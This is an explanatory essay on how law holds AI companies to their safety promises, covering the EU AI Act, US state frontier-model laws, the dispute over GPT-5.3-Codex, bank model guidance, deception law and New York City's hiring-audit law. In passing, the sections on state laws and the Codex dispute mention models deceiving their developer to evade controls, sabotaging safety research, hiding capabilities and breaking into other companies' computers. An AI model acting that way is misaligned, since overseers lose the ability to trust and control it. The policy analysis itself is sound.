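A robot maker could adopt a 60-day limit on how long its rules can be suspended, then drop that limit the next year, unless someone outside the company had the right to object. Regulators and courts sometimes have that right. Most relevant laws require particular controls, hold a company to its published safety plan, or punish it for false statements about its systems. Few tell a company what to promise about its AI.

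How much law applies depends on what the system does. The hiring system is subject to many more AI-specific rules than the support agent, and separate rules apply to companies that train the most powerful models.

### Risk management, records and human oversight

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains the most detailed list of required controls. The list covers "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit and education. It would not normally cover an agent that answers billing questions, though European data protection law would still cover the invoices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

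| Control | Who must have it | What the Act requires | For the hiring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Choose the fairness measure and its limit before the test |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Record each applicant's score and when the system gave it |
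| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Let a recruiter reject a ranking |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | Keep written policies and procedures, and set out who is accountable | Name the manager who answers for a release |
| Responsible use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers with authority, monitor the system and keep its logs | Train the recruiters and let them say no |

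Article 9 prevents a provider from running several fairness tests and then picking the one its system passed. It doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The provider has to judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", so two providers could set different limits and both comply.

The Act generally requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since the break-in that Anthropic discovered in August 2026 had happened in January. The Act also doesn't require any particular protection against editing the logs, such as a hash chain.

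Under Article 14, whose wording Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and interrupt its operation with a "stop" button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. This is sensible, but awareness is a weak remedy, since doctors who had taken a course on judging AI output still followed its errors. The Act doesn't require companies to measure how many bad recommendations their overseers catch. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With narrow exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

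Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to stop. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employee who wants to switch off a hiring system could cite this duty, which is a stronger argument than citing an ethics code.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before their original starting date of 2 August 2026, which many guides still give. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses that moved to the 2027 date. Until then, an employer using a hiring system in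 Europe isn't required to have the controls in the table, but it still has to obey discrimination and data protection law.

According to the preamble to the amending regulation, the delay was caused by late technical standards and by member states that were slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The standards are supposed to turn general duties into steps a provider can follow. The regulation also makes quality management proportionate to a provider's size, without lowering the level of protection the system must achieve.

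The same regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the EU's AI Office make a company's commitments legally binding. This power covers systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. If the Office investigates such a system, the company can offer commitments to put things right, and the Office may make them binding and close the case. If the company breaks them, the Office can reopen the case, impose a fine and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The commitments must concern compliance with the Act, so a voluntary pledge that goes beyond the law would not qualify.

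### Keeping to a published safety framework

Three American states instead have developers of the most advanced models write their own safety frameworks, and can penalise developers that don't follow them. The texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315.

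All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must have a framework. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, how it reviews both before a release, and the internal governance that makes sure all this happens.

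| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must follow its framework from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
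| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

Each law requires a developer to comply with its own framework. A developer that ignored its own threshold used to risk bad publicity, but now the state's attorney general can take it to court. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework. California and Illinois protect employees who report a violation if their job includes responsibility for the risks the law covers, and require large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates on what it has done about the problem. An ethics officer who is overruled on a release can therefore take the concern elsewhere if it involves one of those risks.

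The laws cover only a narrow set of risks. A framework has to address catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't have to cover promises about privacy or fairness. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would not meet that part of the definition. It might meet another part if it had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls.

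The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer just at the revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, so customers and competitors can't sue under these laws if that office decides not to act.

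A developer can also still amend its framework without anyone's consent, and nothing in the three laws prevents it from lowering its own standard. It has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, which makes it harder to amend a promise quietly. In terms of the earlier inequality, the laws help deter developers from breaking a promise but do little to deter them from amending one.

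### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after California's law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026 and the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

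The framework requires extra safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability.

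OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

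The published facts don't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI interpreted its own rule when the stricter reading would have delayed a product, and it published its clarification together with the model that benefited from it. California would have allowed OpenAI to amend the framework before the release if it published a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described what the law requires as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

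Good faith might not be a complete defence. California exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading statements, but it has no such exemption from the duty to follow the framework. If a court found that the safeguards were required, OpenAI's sincere belief that they weren't would probably affect the size of the penalty more than the finding of a violation. Developers could avoid this kind of dispute by following the stricter reading of an unclear rule in their framework until they formally amend the rule.

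The case also suggests that developers have a perverse incentive to keep their commitments vague, because one that writes "we will apply suitable safeguards where appropriate" is much harder to prosecute than one that names a threshold. The state laws require frameworks to cover certain topics, and New York requires them to do so "in detail", but none sets a minimum for the thresholds.

### Independent audits in Illinois

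An auditor with access to internal documents could have checked which interpretation OpenAI's staff had used before the release. Illinois will require such audits every year from 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages AI risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The law itself takes effect in January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties begin (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

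The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to implement the controls and given those people enough power. An auditor would therefore have to examine the kind of issue that determined whether the support agent launched on Friday. If executives overruled all three of a safety officer's objections to releases, a detailed assessment should mention it. Within 30 days,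 the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit covers compliance with the law, which largely leaves the framework's contents up to the developer. A careless developer with a weak framework could pass, while a careful one with a strict framework might have to report several departures. Readers of these reports will need to read both the framework and the verdict. The auditors will also depend on repeat business from a few very large clients, a familiar problem in financial auditing that the ban on conditional fees only partly solves.

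### Independent challenge in banks

American banks have faced similar scrutiny for much longer. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use for decisions such as lending. The guidance is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

The guidance's main principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. Under the guidance, these people need incentives that don't reward them for approving the model, enough expertise to understand it, and enough influence to get changes made. Ethics workers at technology companies lacked much the same things.

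Under the guidance, regulators expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models and have each one validated by people who had neither built nor used it. The validators would examine the model's theory and data, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, they could check a year later how many did. Regulators also expected a review at least once a year, and expected internal audit to check that the whole process worked.

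On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, monitoring and governance as sound principles, but leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that it sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it.

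The new definition of a model also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank ran the support desk, the guidance would not cover its agent, which uses generative AI, or the gate that checks for consent, which applies fixed rules. It would still cover the bank's credit-scoring model. The bank would still have to manage the agent's risks under the general expectation that banks operate safely and soundly, and privacy law would still apply, but neither gives the validation team a specific reason to test the agent.

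The regulators could have kept the principle of "effective challenge" for all AI and left the testing methods open. The principle doesn't depend on the type of model, since someone independent can examine a support agent's permissions and send it fraudulent requests. There is still a reasonable argument for waiting, because validators can compare predicted defaults with actual ones but have no single correct answer to compare an email with, and rules written for today's agents may not suit next year's.

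Regulators said in April that they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request gathers comments and creates no duties, so any specific expectations for agents would have to come later. In the meantime, a bank that values independent challenge can apply it to agents, and the departments it built under the old guidance make this easier.

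### False claims about controls

A company outside these regulated groups can still get into legal trouble by describing controls it doesn't have. American consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices, and a promise about AI can be deceptive if the company doesn't keep it. If the support desk says on its website that every invoice email passes a consent check, and managers know the check has been off since March, the false statement may be illegal even if no law required the check.

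The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban, has applied it to a claim about fairness. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of advertising without evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. The settlement prohibits the company from making such claims unless reliable tests support them. The company could comply by testing its software properly or by removing the claim from its advertising.

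States have similar laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings. These are allegations, but they show how a company's own records can become evidence. An ethics officer's warning that managers ignored may matter a great deal in a lawsuit even if it did not affect the launch.

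Companies that mislead investors can also break securities law. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. The two firms paid $400,000 in total. Delphia had said it used clients' data to make its predictions smarter, but it had not developed that ability.

Vague promises are much safer for a company than precise ones. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the company's ethics code after promoting it. The court treated the code as "inherently aspirational", so publishing it did not amount to a promise that everyone would follow it. Given such decisions, a lawyer may advise a company to write "we strive to protect your data" rather than make a specific pledge about consent. Deception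 law therefore helps enforce precise commitments but also discourages companies from making them.

When US federal prosecutors decide whether to charge a company with a crime and what penalty to seek, they consider its compliance programme. Under Justice Department guidance, they assess whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and power to work, and works in practice. In September 2024 the department added questions about AI, such as how the company monitors whether its AI works as intended and what standard of human decision-making it measures the AI against.

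Prosecutors ask about practice to catch the cosmetic programmes that Krawiec described. At the support desk, a prosecutor could ask for the overrides and the results of tests with fake requests, and ask what happened to the last employee who refused an approval. But prosecutors ask these questions only when they suspect a crime, and breaking a purely voluntary promise usually isn't one.

### Guidance for agents and certificates for companies

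In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, official guidance that fits the support agent unusually well. The framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before deployment, making named people accountable for it, testing and monitoring it, and telling users what it can do. It also suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes or hard-to-undo actions and checking whether that approval remains effective.

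However, the framework is voluntary. A company can cite it publicly without following it in deployment, unless a customer contract requires compliance or the company's claim to follow it is deceptive.

Some companies go further and pay for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews that an organisation uses to manage AI. An outside certification body checks whether the management system meets the standard and rechecks it periodically.

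The certificate shows that an independent auditor found an organised process within a stated scope. This has some value because many companies have scattered responsibilities and no budget for the work. The certificate doesn't show that a particular AI system is safe or fair, or that the company keeps every promise on its website. The scope may cover only one product or office, and the company can leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it justifies doing so. The certificate also doesn't by itself prove compliance with the EU AI Act.

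Before buying the support agent from a certified supplier, a customer should ask for the certification's scope and the list of controls it covers, then test the gate by trying to get an invoice past it.

### Does a legal duty change practice? Evidence from New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares groups' selection rates, much like the four-fifths test. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published results show large disparities.

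*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what job seekers could see at 391 employers. Its 155 student investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures look like mass disobedience, but the law makes it impossible to tell. Employers have substantial discretion to decide whether their own tool is covered, and one that decides it isn't doesn't have to publish anything. The compliance rate therefore depends on a number that nobody outside the companies knows:

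| If this many of the 391 employers used a covered tool | Share that published an audit |
|---|---|
| 391 | 5% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 18 (the ones that published) | 100% |

The study's title refers to the problem that outsiders can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

The definition makes it easy to claim an exemption. FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?* explains that a tool is covered if its score or other simplified output is the only or most important criterion in a selection, or if it overrides a human decision. An employer can say that recruiters consider other factors besides the score and decide for themselves. Yet people who used a severely biased model to choose candidates made choices almost as biased as its recommendations. A tool can escape the audit because a person is nominally in charge, even if that person nearly always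 follows its recommendations.

Employers also have an incentive to decide that their tools aren't covered. An employer that publishes a selection ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, but if it decides that its tool isn't covered, it publishes nothing. The employers with the worst results have the most to gain from that decision, so the published audits probably make hiring tools in general look better than they are.

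Weak enforcement made the exemption safer to claim. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate reviews. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA. The city has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

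Consumer Reports, which took part in the research on job seekers, concluded in *New Research* that the law was falling short of its goals. The law may still have had some effect, since at least 18 employers published audits that no earlier city law had required. But none of these findings shows whether any employer's hiring became fairer. To learn that, researchers would need selection rates from before and after the audits, along with rates from similar employers that weren't audited.

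Other laws make this kind of silence harder. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that thinks its hiring software isn't high-risk must document why before selling it and show the assessment to the authorities on request. This exemption doesn't cover software that profiles individual applicants. New York State and Illinois define the developers they cover by computing power and revenue, and require the large ones to file a disclosure statement. Illinois will publish the names of those that have filed, so a missing name will be noticeable.

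New York City could do the same by requiring every employer of a certain size to file a signed statement of whether software scores its applicants and, if the employer claims an exemption, who decided it was exempt and why. The 373 employers without a published audit would then have to publish one, explain why they don't need to, or sign a false statement. An inspector could pick 30 of the explanations at random and compare them with what the recruiters' software recommended and whom the employer interviewed.
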